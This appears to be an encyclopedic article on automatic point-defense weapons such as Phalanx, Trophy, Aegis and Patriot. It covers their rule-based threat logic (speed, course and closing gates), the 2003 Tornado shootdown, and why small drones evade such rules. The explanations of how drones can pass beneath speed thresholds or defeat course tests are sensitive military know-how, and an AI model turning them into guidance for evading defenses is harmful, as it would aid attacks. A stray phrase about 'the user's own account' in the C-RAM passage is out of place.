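# Machine-Learning Classifiers in Automatic Point-Defense Weapons

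## Automatic point defenses and why they were accepted

Point-defense weapons protect one ship, vehicle or site against threats that are already close. A close-in weapon system (CIWS) is a ship's last layer of gun or missile defense, with its own sensors and fire control. An active protection system (APS) protects an armored vehicle by intercepting rockets, missiles or drones just before they hit. Both can run in automatic mode, in which the system detects, selects and fires on targets without a person approving each shot, though an operator can stop it.

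Some automatic point-defense weapons have been in service since the 1980s, and their software has long relied on fixed rules about an object's speed, course and time to impact. These rules work poorly for small, slow drones, so developers have begun to add learned classifiers, which use parameters fitted to example data to assign an object to a class, such as drone or bird. How much this change matters depends on how automatic fire worked before it and why armed forces and many scholars found that acceptable.

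### Phalanx and Trophy

*Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann 2025), an article from the US Navy's weapons center at Dahlgren, describes Phalanx as the most widely deployed CIWS. Phalanx guards a ship against anti-ship missiles and aircraft with a 20 mm Gatling gun, a radar and an electro-optical sensor (in effect a camera). The Navy wanted a defense that could stand alone, so Phalanx detects and aims at targets on its own, although engineers have since connected it to Aegis, the larger combat system on many American warships. A variant called SeaRAM keeps the Phalanx sensors but replaces the gun with a longer-range missile launcher.

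Phalanx guns are also used on land. The US Army needed to stop rockets and mortar shells falling on bases in Iraq, which led to C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), a network of radars, warning systems and Phalanx guns. Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff presented it in 2016 at an expert meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The proceedings, ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), describe in some detail what people do and what the machine does.

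Most of the human work happens before the system is activated. The commander decides when to switch it on. A computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to calculate "engagement zones", the regions in which the gun will fire once it is active. After activation, the radar detects incoming projectiles, and the software estimates their trajectories and aims the gun. The commander watches and can deactivate the weapon at any time, but does not approve individual bursts. Rounds that miss destroy themselves in the air, which lowers the risk to people below. A speaker who was asked about civilian casualties said that nobody had reported a collateral-damage incident in 11 years. This is the user's own account and covers only reported incidents.

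Trophy, an Israeli APS for tanks and other armored vehicles, works over much shorter distances. Its radar detects incoming munitions, typically rocket-propelled grenades. If the computer calculates that a munition will hit the vehicle, the system fires a burst of small metal balls at it. Crews normally switch Trophy on for a whole operation, such as one journey, and that single decision covers every shot until they switch it off.

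A participant at the 2016 meeting asked what should happen if Trophy were mounted on an unmanned vehicle and the radio link failed. The speaker replied that nobody should use it where communications are unreliable, and that an operator who let it run anyway would be responsible for the consequences. He knew of no reported civilian casualties in Trophy's first five years of operational use.

### The time available

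The usual explanation for automatic mode is that the threat arrives too quickly. The time to impact is the distance divided by the closing speed. The speeds and distances below are round, illustrative figures and do not describe any particular weapon.

The first case is a sea-skimming missile, which a ship's radar cannot detect until it rises above the horizon. With both heights in meters, the radar horizon in kilometers is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), which allows for the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. For a radar 15 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, this gives about 25 km. This example assumes that the gun can hit the missile only in the last 2 km of its approach.

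| Threat | Speed | Distance at first detection | Time to impact | Time inside the last 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic anti-ship missile | 300 m/s | 25 km | 83 s | 6.7 s |
| Supersonic anti-ship missile | 750 m/s | 25 km | 33 s | 2.7 s |
| Rocket-propelled grenade | 250 m/s | 200 m | 0.8 s | under 1 s (whole flight) |

The gun has to open fire before the missile comes within range, because bullets take time to reach it. At an average of 800 m/s, they take 2.5 seconds to cover 2 km, and the supersonic missile covers almost 2 km in the same time. To meet it 2 km out, the gun must fire when the missile is about 3.9 km away, or about five seconds from the ship. The gun must fire at the subsonic missile when that missile is about nine seconds from the ship.

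The case for automatic fire at sea depends on supersonic missiles, late detection, or several missiles arriving at once, because a crew would have more than a minute to approve a shot at a single subsonic missile detected at the horizon on a clear day. A grenade fired at a vehicle from 200 m arrives in 0.8 seconds, which never leaves enough time for a person to approve the shot. Someone waiting for a signal needs roughly a quarter of a second just to press a button, without deciding whether to press it. In the same 0.8 seconds, the system must build a track (the record of one object's position and motion from repeated detections), predict the grenade's path, aim and fire.

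### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Writers on these weapons classify them as automatic, automated or autonomous, but disagree about where to draw the lines. In one common usage, the three words mark increasing complexity. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, describe automatic devices as those with a simple, mechanical response to an input, like a toaster or a trip wire. Automated systems, such as a programmable thermostat, follow more complex rules. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, so that inspecting the code would not be enough to directly predict their behavior. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of a thermostat that learns.

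The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reviewed the same vocabulary in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). It cites Andrew Williams's definition, in which an automated system follows predefined rules and anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. British doctrine used nearly the same wording. At the ICRC's earlier expert meeting, summarized in ICRC (2014), a speaker said that automatic systems act on deterministic instructions, whereas autonomous systems reason with probabilities, which introduces uncertainty. The speaker expected future military systems to be hybrids of the two.

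On this scale, a rule-based point defense is near the automatic end. It compares measurements with limits written by people, and the same track always gives the same result. Someone who knew the limits could work out beforehand whether a given object would draw fire. Purists would call Phalanx automated rather than automatic, because its calculations are much more complex than a trip wire's.

Another usage defines autonomy by the human's role, regardless of the system's complexity. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive called a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Phalanx in automatic mode meets that definition. It belongs to the subclass of human-supervised autonomous weapons. In that subclass, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), no human has decided on the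 specific targets, but operators can monitor the weapon and halt it. The ICRC's working definition also covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, however simple its software. Hall, by contrast, called C-RAM semi-autonomous because it mixes human decisions with automation.

One gun can therefore carry three labels. Scharre and Horowitz explain the confusion by separating three things that people mean by autonomy: the relationship between human and machine, the machine's complexity, and the kind of decision it takes over. These vary independently. A mine and a toaster are about equally simple, and nobody supervises either once it is set, but the mine takes over a far more serious decision. All three speakers in the opening session of the 2016 ICRC meeting agreed that no clear line divides automated from autonomous weapons, and one of them, Alan Schuller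 of the US Naval War College, called the attempt to draw one futile.

The separation matters for learned classifiers because adding one to a point defense makes the software more complex but may change nothing else. The operator can keep the same switch and screen, and the weapon's official category need not change.

### Five reasons for accepting automatic fire

Experts at the 2014 meeting distinguished between why a military would want a weapon to fire on its own and what makes that acceptable. The ICRC summary includes the need to act faster than a human can among the reasons for wanting autonomy. Its longer list of grounds for accepting autonomy includes the type of task, the type of target, the surroundings, the time frame, the form of human oversight and the predictability of the weapon. Debate about point defense usually draws on both lists, and five reasons recur.

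The usual reason given for accepting automatic point defenses is lack of time. Scharre and Horowitz write that in the situations where countries use these defenses, it would be "physically impossible" for a person to approve each engagement and still defend effectively, as when a rapid barrage of missiles or rockets is fired at a base or vehicle with people in it. Kunstmann likewise writes that the Navy wanted a response faster than human reactions.

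Point defenses were also accepted because they fire at objects. Scharre and Horowitz list missiles, rockets and aircraft as targets, and stress that the weapons do not target people. An official explained at the 2014 meeting that American policy accepted supervised autonomous weapons for lethal use against vehicles and materiel, in local defense only, and required extra review before anyone developed one to target humans. One participant in 2016 went further and said that such weapons were not "lethal" at all because they were anti-materiel. The distinction between objects and people is less clear for aircraft, since many have crews.

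A third reason for acceptance is that point defenses may fire on their own only in a narrow range of cases. The objects and situations in which a system may do so are called its engagement envelope, and for point defenses this has been small enough to write down in advance. Speakers in 2014 described limits on the task (such as defense against rockets), the type of target and the setting, with most use at sea or on land away from towns. C-RAM's software limits the setting by marking out engagement zones, which are volumes of sky, before the gun is live. Trophy has no fixed zone because the vehicle moves, but its envelope stays small because an object must be on course to hit the vehicle.

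Schuller argues that if a human precisely describes a target and the machine finds and attacks exactly that, the human selected the target, even if they were nowhere near the trigger at that moment. His legal test is whether one can reasonably trace the machine's action back to a person's decision to attack that target or class of target. Tight operating limits make this easy, but the argument holds only as long as the description is precise and the machine keeps to it.

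Predictability is closely tied to this. It means how well the people who switch a system on can foresee what it will fire at and with what effect. A speaker at the 2016 ICRC meeting said that highly automated weapons had remained predictable because their makers and users restricted the weapons' tasks and the context of use. He thought a weapon might be unlawful if nobody could reasonably predict that it would comply with the law of war. Another speaker said that every such system contains a model of the environment it can operate in, and that its behavior becomes unpredictable outside that environment or when the environment changes unexpectedly.

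Predictability differs from reliability, which the ICRC report defines as knowledge of how often the machine will function as intended. Iron Dome, Israel's missile defense against rockets, illustrates the difference. A speaker put its interception rate at almost 90 percent but also mentioned cases in which it had misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats. A commander can infer little from a good average about which objects the system will misidentify.

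The last reason is that an operator supervises automatic mode in real time and can break off the firing. Scharre and Horowitz add that the operators are on the same base or vehicle as the weapon, so they can reach the hardware and shut it down even after a software fault or a cyberattack. They also acknowledge that, because engagements are so short, an operator may not be able to prevent an inappropriate one but can reliably stop any that would follow. A participant in 2014 had already wondered how meaningful supervision is when the time window is extremely short. When the question came up again in 2016, the reply was that C-RAM runs only for limited periods.

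All of this developed around weapons whose rules a person could read. At the 2016 meeting, several participants said machine learning would raise serious questions about predictability. One pointed out that a machine that has learned to recognize an image does so only on the basis of what it has "seen" before, whether it learned in advance or during operation. They were discussing autonomous weapons in general and did not mention the problem of telling a drone from a gull near a warship. That problem has since become a practical one for the people who build and buy point defenses. It raises the question of whether the five reasons still hold when fitted parameters replace some of the rules.

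## How rule-based threat logic decides to fire

Phalanx is the easiest of these weapons to follow step by step because the whole sequence runs inside one mount, which holds its radars, computer and gun. GulfLINK, a US military website, lists the automatic functions as search, detection, threat evaluation, acquisition, track, firing, target destruction, kill assessment and cease fire. General Dynamics (2024), which makes the gun, describes much the same sequence as "completely autonomous". Neither source explains how threat evaluation works. Most of the detail below comes from a former American sailor's essay on NavWeaps, a reference site about naval guns. The essay is less authoritative than a Navy manual, but it is consistent with the Navy documents cited here.

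### From first echo to ceasefire

The search radar turns 90 times a minute, so it sweeps past a given bearing every two-thirds of a second. It detects moving objects and suppresses echoes from stationary ones. In trials aboard the destroyer USS Bigelow in 1977, it distinguished small missile-like targets from nearby islands despite heavy jamming. According to the NavWeaps essay, the radar first detects a missile at 10 nautical miles (18.5 km), where the computer starts a track. A missile flying at 300 m/s moves 200 m between sweeps, and the computer calculates its course and speed from the successive positions.

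The computer checks the track against its threat logic, the part of fire control that determines whether the weapon should engage. The system assigns a priority to each track that passes and can handle up to six at a time. At about 5 nautical miles (9.3 km), a second radar with a narrower beam locks onto the most urgent track, and the gun follows it.

Pointing the gun is a separate step from deciding to fire. The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* describes a video in which a Phalanx follows a passing airliner with its barrel, then lowers the barrel, while sailors nearby tell it "no".

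The gun opens fire at about 2 nautical miles (3.7 km). NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* gives nearly the same figure, 4,000 yards, for the version that entered service in 1988. At 300 m/s, a missile would take about 31 seconds from first detection to radar lock, another 19 to reach the point where the gun fires, and 12 more to reach the ship.

Whether the weapon fires by itself depends on its mode. The U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), a training course for the sailors who run such systems, explains that in manual mode the computer runs the same evaluation as in automatic mode but only shows a "recommend fire" signal, and the operator fires. The threat logic therefore also determines what the operator is advised to shoot. In standby mode the weapon does not fire. USS Stark's Phalanx was in standby in 1987 when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

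Once the gun is firing, the tracking radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the gun to close it, a method called closed-loop spotting. According to the NavWeaps essay, the third round is usually on target. If so, that reflects the initial aim rather than the correction, because the third round leaves the barrel within 0.04 seconds of the first, long before any round gets near the missile.

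The computer stops firing at a target once it counts the target as killed. A target counts as killed if it vanishes from the radar, or if its speed and direction change abruptly as the airframe breaks up. The computer then moves to the next threat or ceases fire. Stopping promptly matters because a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts only about 20 seconds at the highest rate of fire. The kill test can go wrong. In a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone and then fired again at the falling wreck, which it still classed as a threat. Rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer.

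### Three tests and no identity check

According to the NavWeaps essay, the threat logic applies three tests to a track. The object must be getting closer to the ship, it must be able to hit the ship on its present heading or by maneuvering, and its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum. Each test is a gate, a fixed limit on a measured quantity that a track must satisfy before the weapon engages it. The operator can adjust the speed limits by hand. The essay gives no figures for them, but the Navy's training course lists the intended air targets as anti-ship missiles and "high-speed, low-level aircraft", which fits a minimum speed well above that of a bird.

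Phalanx does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar sends a coded query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. A friendly jet that flew fast and straight at the ship could pass all three tests. The crew must keep friendly aircraft away or keep the weapon out of automatic mode while they are near.

Later versions also carry an infrared camera for slower targets such as small boats and helicopters. The War Zone reports that crews use the cameras to identify targets by eye and fire the gun manually at small boats. The speed gate thus applies to targets too fast for a person to check by eye.

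### Calculating the closest approach

Phalanx's code is not public, but the standard geometry behind a test of whether an object could hit the ship is simple. Let **r** be the object's position relative to the ship and **v** its velocity relative to the ship. If neither turns, the object's position after t seconds is **r** + **v**t. The squared distance is then

|**r**|² + 2t(**r**·**v**) + t²|**v**|²

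Setting its derivative to zero gives the time of closest approach, and putting that time back in gives the miss distance:

t = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|²

d = |**r** + **v**t|

The first test depends on the sign of t, which is positive if the object is closing and negative if it has already passed its closest point.

For a missile 5 km away with **r** = (5000, 0) m and **v** = (−300, 6) m/s, the dot product is −1,500,000 and |**v**|² is 90,036, so t is about 16.7 seconds. The missile is then at roughly (2, 100) m, so d is about 100 m.

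On a straight path, this missile would miss a ship whose side is less than 100 m from the reference point at its center. But the missile can turn. To move sideways by a distance d in time t, it needs a constant sideways acceleration of about 2d/t². Here that is 0.72 m/s², less than a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, which any guided missile can manage. So the course gate has to admit objects whose present heading would take them past the ship, and it has to be especially wide at long range.

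The table applies one set of invented gates to four objects, all starting at (5000, 0) m. To pass, an object must be closing, with d at most 300 m and a speed between 100 and 1,000 m/s.

| Object | Velocity (m/s) | t | d | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | (−300, 6) | 16.7 s | 100 m | 300 m/s | Engage |
| Departing aircraft | (200, 0) | −25 s | already past | 200 m/s | Reject: not closing |
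| Crossing airliner | (−100, 200) | 10 s | 4,470 m | 224 m/s | Reject: course |
| Gull | (−15, 0) | 333 s | 0 m | 15 m/s | Reject: speed |

The gull is flying straight at the ship, so it passes the closing test. Its miss distance is zero, so it also does better than the missile on the course test. Only the minimum speed keeps the gun from firing at it. Lowering that limit to catch slower threats, such as small drones, also allows birds to pass the speed test.

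### The same question on a tank, and a longer list on a destroyer

An APS only has to determine whether the object will hit its own vehicle. The closest-approach formulas work here too, but with much smaller margins. A grenade fired from 200 m at the front of a tank 3.7 m wide hits the edge of the tank if its path is half a degree off the center line. At one degree off, it passes about 1.6 m to the side and the system should hold its fire. The radar has well under a second to measure the path that precisely. The calculation must also account for gravity, because a grenade falls about 3 m during a 0.8-second flight.

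An unguided grenade can't steer, so the system doesn't need as wide a course gate as a ship does to allow for turning missiles. The system also uses this gate to ignore a grenade aimed at the next vehicle in the column.

Lappin reports in *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats* that Trophy uses four radar antennas to scan 360 degrees around the turret and turns one of two launchers toward the threat. Its designers planned for conventional anti-tank projectiles, not objects arriving from high above. Some Israeli tank battalions in Gaza fitted metal cages over their turrets to protect against attacks from above. Rafael, the manufacturer, has since announced an upgrade against drones and missiles that dive onto the roof, but declined to describe how it works.

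The Aegis combat system processes far more information than either. The U.S. Navy fact file *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a centralized, automated system that runs "from detection to kill" and whose radar can track more than 100 targets. According to NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains its ships, Aegis software merges data from several sensors into one track. Operators normally choose the weapon, and the software calculates the timing and the intercept point. When speed matters, the system automates critical tasks.

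Crews configure that automation by loading if-then rules called doctrine statements. A hypothetical statement might have the system engage a track without waiting for approval if the track has no friendly identity, is closing, is below 100 m, is faster than 250 m/s and is within 20 km. Another might only raise an alert or assign an identity to the track.

*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a U.S. Department of Defense specification for the manuals that go with ships' combat systems, covers this feature in general terms without naming Aegis. It refers to a "doctrine management function" through which people manually enter doctrine to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions. It also requires manuals to describe every factor in threat evaluation, including the threat's position relative to the defended zone, its identity, course, speed and altitude. Identity is the main addition to the three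 Phalanx tests.

Phalanx has built-in tests, and the operator can adjust some of their limits. Aegis crews can also choose which conditions lead to which response, so the engagement envelope may differ between two ships with identical equipment, or on the same ship from one week to the next.

### Why people can inspect such rules

If Phalanx's minimum target speed is set to 100 m/s, it would not fire at an aircraft flying at 90 m/s, whatever the aircraft's shape, color or radar echo. An engineer can predict this by looking up the limit.

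The boundary of the course gate is nearly as easy to work out. If θ is the angle between an object's heading and the direct line to the ship, then d = |**r**| sin θ. With the invented limit of 300 m, an object 5 km away passes the gate only if its heading is within 3.4 degrees of that line. At 1 km the angle widens to about 17 degrees. A planner could use these figures to route friendly helicopters around the ship, and a tester could fly targets just inside and just outside each limit.

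The same property helps investigators after the event. If the system recorded the track, they can run its values through the gates and find which condition made the system fire or hold fire. In the table above, the gull fails only the speed gate.

The gates act on radar measurements, which contain errors. For the missile in the example, an error of 1 m/s in sideways velocity shifts the predicted miss distance by about 17 m, so an object close to a limit may fall on either side of it. Long lists of doctrine statements are also harder to check than three gates, because a person can read every statement and still overlook how two of them interact.

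Readable rules can also omit important checks, and none of the three tests concerns what lies behind the target. In the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, when an Iraqi missile approached. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud. Four rounds hit Missouri, about 5 km away, without injuring anyone. The NavWeaps essay calls this a malfunction, and a cloud drifting on the wind should indeed have failed the speed test. But the software and mechanical stops that keep the gun from hitting its own ship don't protect other ships nearby.

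### The Tornado shot down in 2003

The best-documented case of a human-readable rule leading to the wrong target involves Patriot, an American missile system with a much longer range than any point-defense weapon. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

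The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 m). On the Patriot crew's screen, the jet's track carried the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired, in accordance with their rules of engagement, and killed both men in the Tornado.

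The inquiry board could identify which rule had failed. Patriot's software sorted missiles by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were "therefore very broad", so a jet descending toward that airfield met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

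Those criteria were not secret, and the Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, so someone could have compared the two beforehand and seen the overlap. The board found that the people who wrote the return procedures could also have considered where the Patriot batteries were, which might have put the Tornado on a different route.

The criteria were one of several contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could query the encrypted IFF mode but lacked the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew saw little of the wider air picture. An official American account, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification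 to the failed transponder. The British board agreed that an IFF reply would have prevented the shot, but it did not consider the transponder failure a sufficient explanation, because a classification rule has to cope with friendly aircraft whose transponders break.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record over the whole campaign. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the panel judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. In the other two engagements, Patriot mistakenly fired at friendly aircraft and killed three crew members, after its software had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

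Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot at only about one in 20,000. The panel pointed out that with some 60 Patriot units watching that much traffic, even very unlikely failures could lead to deaths. Broad criteria were dangerous when friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, though they might do little harm in a sky full of enemy missiles.

The panel also wrote that the incidents involved complex chains of events, and that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. Investigators therefore cannot always trace a shot to its cause, even when the rule is easy to read, because they also need a record of the values that went into it.

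Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a CNAS essay (2017) by John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with the system in the late 1970s. In the Tornado case, the crew made the decision to launch the missile, but this did not prevent the error. They had about a minute to decide. According to the British report, if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognizing false alarms. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training.

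## Why small drones defeat rules about speed and course

A small quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, fails the minimum-speed test, as the gull did in the worked example. Lowering the limit lets both pass, and a radar's other routine measurements do little to tell them apart.

### Where drones and birds overlap

Alerstam, Rosén and colleagues (2007), in *Flight Speeds among Bird Species*, tracked migrating birds of 138 species by radar and found mean airspeeds of 8 to 23 m/s. Gulls and birds of prey were among the slower fliers, geese and pigeons flew at 15 to 20 m/s, and some diving ducks were faster. *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) gives 5 to 20 m/s as typical of small, low-flying objects, including both consumer drones and birds.

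Wind widens the overlap between bird and drone speeds, because a radar on the surface measures speed over the ground. A duck flying at 20 m/s with a 10 m/s tailwind moves over the ground at 30 m/s, as fast as a quick quadcopter. A gull flying at 10 m/s into a 10 m/s headwind stays in place, like a hovering drone.

Size is no better a guide. Radar cross-section measures how large an object looks to a radar, in square meters. *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar* (2023) gives about 100 m² for a jet and 0.1 m² for a small quadcopter. *Compact-Range RCS Measurements and Modeling of Small Drones* (2019) cites a lower average of about 0.05 m² for a DJI Phantom 3, a popular consumer quadcopter, and *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022) cites 0.02 m² for another DJI model. *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* puts the Phantom series as low as 0.005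 m². The figure depends on the model, the radar's frequency and the angle of view. Birds look about as large as small drones at some frequencies, and *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) still gives that similarity as a reason to look for other features.

| Measure | Anti-ship missile | Fixed-wing attack drone | Small quadcopter | Bird | Shared by quadcopters and birds |
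|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 300–750 m/s | About 50 m/s | 0–30 m/s, some faster | 8–23 m/s on average, before wind | Almost the whole bird range |
| Radar cross-section | Rarely published | Rarely published | 0.005–0.1 m² | Similar at some frequencies | Most of the range |
| Height | About 5 m near the ship | Varies, often ends in a dive | Often below 50 m | Sea level to 3,600 m | Everything below 50 m |
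| Path | Toward the ship, with turns | Steady, cannot hover | Any, including hovering | Any, with turns and circling | Nearly every path |

The missile figures are the illustrative ones used earlier. The speed for fixed-wing attack drones is the one usually reported for the Shahed-136, the Iranian-designed, propeller-driven drone that Russia has used in large numbers against Ukraine. The 50 m height is a buyer's requirement rather than a measurement. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wanted sensors that could detect small drones below that height, according to Military Times' *Pentagon wants counter drone sensors to protect US infrastructure and fast* (2026). Alerstam and colleagues tracked birds from sea level up to 3,600 m.

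*An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* (2024) goes further than the table, describing the speeds and trajectories of drones and birds as potentially "nearly identical". The description fits a drone on a routine flight better than one diving at a tank, but a weapon that waits for the dive loses most of its warning time.

A small echo also delays the start of the track. A radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section. A quadcopter's cross-section of 0.02 m² is 1/5,000 of the jet's, so under ideal conditions the radar detects it at about an eighth of the distance. Aircraft radars often do worse because they are designed to suppress echoes from small, slow, low-flying objects. *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* cites UK Civil Aviation Authority tests in which standard airport-surveillance radar could not reliably track small quadcopters beyond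 500 m.

### What each repair costs

An engineer could lower the hypothetical minimum speed from 100 m/s to 5 m/s so that a quadcopter approaching at 7 m/s meets it. Every bird species in the radar study by Alerstam and colleagues would then meet it too, at its average speed in still air.

A minimum of 25 m/s would keep most birds out on a calm day, but it would also miss any drone flown at 20 m/s. The attacker chooses the speed and could learn the limit by trial. A speed rule works better against the Shahed-136. A minimum of 40 m/s would catch it and reject nearly all birds, even in a moderate tailwind. But that rule would also admit light aircraft and many helicopters, which cruise at around 60 m/s, and a friendly helicopter returning to its ship flies straight at it.

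Tahmoush (2023), in *UAV discrimination from birds using radar track information*, writes that drone radars can also be overwhelmed because far more of their tracks come from birds and other moving clutter than from drones. Mistaking a bird for a drone distracts the operator of a surveillance radar, but it could make a weapon in automatic mode fire a burst over the sea or a town. Twenty one-second bursts would empty a Phalanx magazine.

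Adding a size limit would not fix the speed gate. *Wind as Driver of Bird and Bat Abundance* (2025), an offshore radar study, found that tracks fainter than about 0.003 m² differed from the rest and moved at roughly wind speed. Discarding such tracks might remove some clutter, but the lowest Phantom figure, 0.005 m², is less than twice that cutoff.

Lowering the minimum speed for targets also allows civilian drones to qualify. A photographer's quadcopter and one carrying a grenade can be the same model, flying at the same speed and height, and a weapon cannot distinguish them by motion unless the armed one heads for what the weapon is defending.

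Drones can also evade the course test, which measures heading. A hovering drone has zero velocity and therefore no heading, so the formula for the time of closest approach divides by zero and the rule gives no result. A drone moving sideways 200 m in front of a vehicle is already at its closest point, so the test does not count it as approaching, but it may be filming the vehicle for an artillery crew or about to turn toward it.

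Dropping the course test would let the weapon engage both, along with everything else that passes by. With the 17-degree limit worked out earlier for an object 1 km from the ship, about one in ten birds flying in random directions would pass the test. At 5 km, about one in 50 would. Dropping the test would therefore admit about ten times as many birds at 1 km and about 50 times as many at 5 km.

The effect is larger for a vehicle, because its course gate is narrower. For a tank 3.7 m wide, only about one in 340 randomly directed objects at 200 m is on course to hit it. The course test prevents most of the shots an APS would otherwise fire at objects that are no danger to the vehicle.

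### Attacks from above on vehicles

Drones can also attack an armored vehicle's thin roof. TWZ's *Trophy Armored Vehicle Protection System Gains New Ability To Defeat Drones* reported in October 2024 that Hamas used drones to drop small munitions onto Merkava tanks, which carry Trophy, during its attack on southern Israel on October 7, 2023. It is unclear whether the tanks' Trophy systems were switched on, so the attack does not show that Trophy failed while operating.

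A drone in a steep dive passes the course test, since it is heading for the vehicle. It can still escape because the radar or launcher does not reach high enough, or because the drone is too slow to meet a speed threshold set for rockets. A drone that hovers overhead and drops a grenade is harder to handle with rules. The drone itself never approaches, and the grenade starts its fall from rest. Ignoring air resistance, a grenade released at 50 m falls for 3.2 seconds and lands at 31 m/s, about an eighth of the speed of the rocket-propelled grenade in the earlier example. From 100 m it falls for 4.5 seconds. Designers must therefore either let the system fire at a drone that is not on course to hit anything, or have it intercept a small, slow object falling from directly above.

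The makers have only outlined their solutions. A Rafael representative told Calibre Defence, in *IAV 2025* (2025), that tests in 2024 had shown Trophy could intercept drones after "some software upgrades, and minor changes to the hardware". In one live-fire test, a Trophy mounted on a test rig hit a large jet-powered drone that was diving almost vertically. The representative added that Trophy could not be the only air defense for moving forces.

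Shephard's *Active protection systems*, an October 2026 article produced in partnership with Rafael, lists software releases, "parameter refinement" and wider engagement capabilities as ways to keep Trophy up to date. Refining parameters could mean moving the gates. Egozi, a trade journalist who relies partly on unnamed sources, reports in *AI Supercharges Rafael's TROPHY Active Protection System* (March 2026) that Rafael has also added artificial intelligence to detection and classification, mainly to counter attacks from above. Neither article gives any limits for the gates.

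Elbit, which makes Iron Fist, has disclosed even less. In January 2026 it released a video of the system hitting quadcopters and small fixed-wing drones. TWZ's *Iron Fist Active Protection System For Armor Can Shoot Down Drones* notes that the drones approached either level or at about 45 degrees. It was unclear, according to the article, how the system would handle steeper attacks or what Elbit had changed. Shephard's *Armed drone protection to be added to Iron Fist and Trophy* cites an unnamed Israeli defense ministry source who said the makers of both systems developed the anti-drone feature after an urgent request from the ministry and tested it successfully. ynet's *מול מאות לקוחות מהעולם* reports that at a demonstration in late 2026, Elbit presented Iron Fist as a vehicle's last layer of defense against low-flying drones and anti-tank weapons.

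These are mostly makers' claims, and they include neither a success rate nor a count of false alarms. They also imply a very wide speed gate. *Elbit Systems' Iron Fist APS to enhance the survivability* (2026), an Elbit release in EDR Magazine, reports that Iron Fist stopped more than a dozen 120 mm tank rounds in a September 2025 demonstration. These rounds fly at roughly 1,700 m/s. A single speed gate that admitted both them and a slow quadcopter would exclude little except stationary objects. A designer could instead use separate rules for fast and slow objects, but would still have to tell slow drones from birds.

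Russia's experience suggests that older designs need changes to counter small drones. Shephard describes footage from July 2026 in which a small piloted drone appears to hit the rear of a Russian T-72 tank fitted with the Arena-M APS, and the system does not visibly react. As Shephard says, one encounter cannot establish how well Arena-M works, and the footage does not show whether the radar missed the drone or the rules rejected it.

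### How much time a drone leaves

Drones are slow, which weakens the usual reason for automatic fire. The Defense Innovation Unit's *CUAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement*, a requirement with a May 2026 deadline, gives figures for estimating the time available to respond. It calls for add-on recognition for remotely operated gun mounts, with detection at about 600 m, engagement at no less than about 100 m, and drones moving at up to 30 m/s "or faster".

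A drone detected at 600 m and flying in at 30 m/s would cover the full distance in 20 seconds. It would reach the 100 m line in about 17 seconds, and bullets need well under a second to travel that far. Military Times reported a detection range greater than 600 m, which would add a little time. The table lists this time beside those for the earlier threats and divides the time by ten for an attack in which ten weapons arrive together.

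| Threat | Speed | Distance at first detection | Time to impact | Time per target if ten arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic anti-ship missile | 300 m/s | 25 km | 83 s | 8.3 s |
| Supersonic anti-ship missile | 750 m/s | 25 km | 33 s | 3.3 s |
| Rocket-propelled grenade | 250 m/s | 200 m | 0.8 s | 0.08 s |
| Small drone, DIU figures | 30 m/s | 600 m | 20 s | 2 s |
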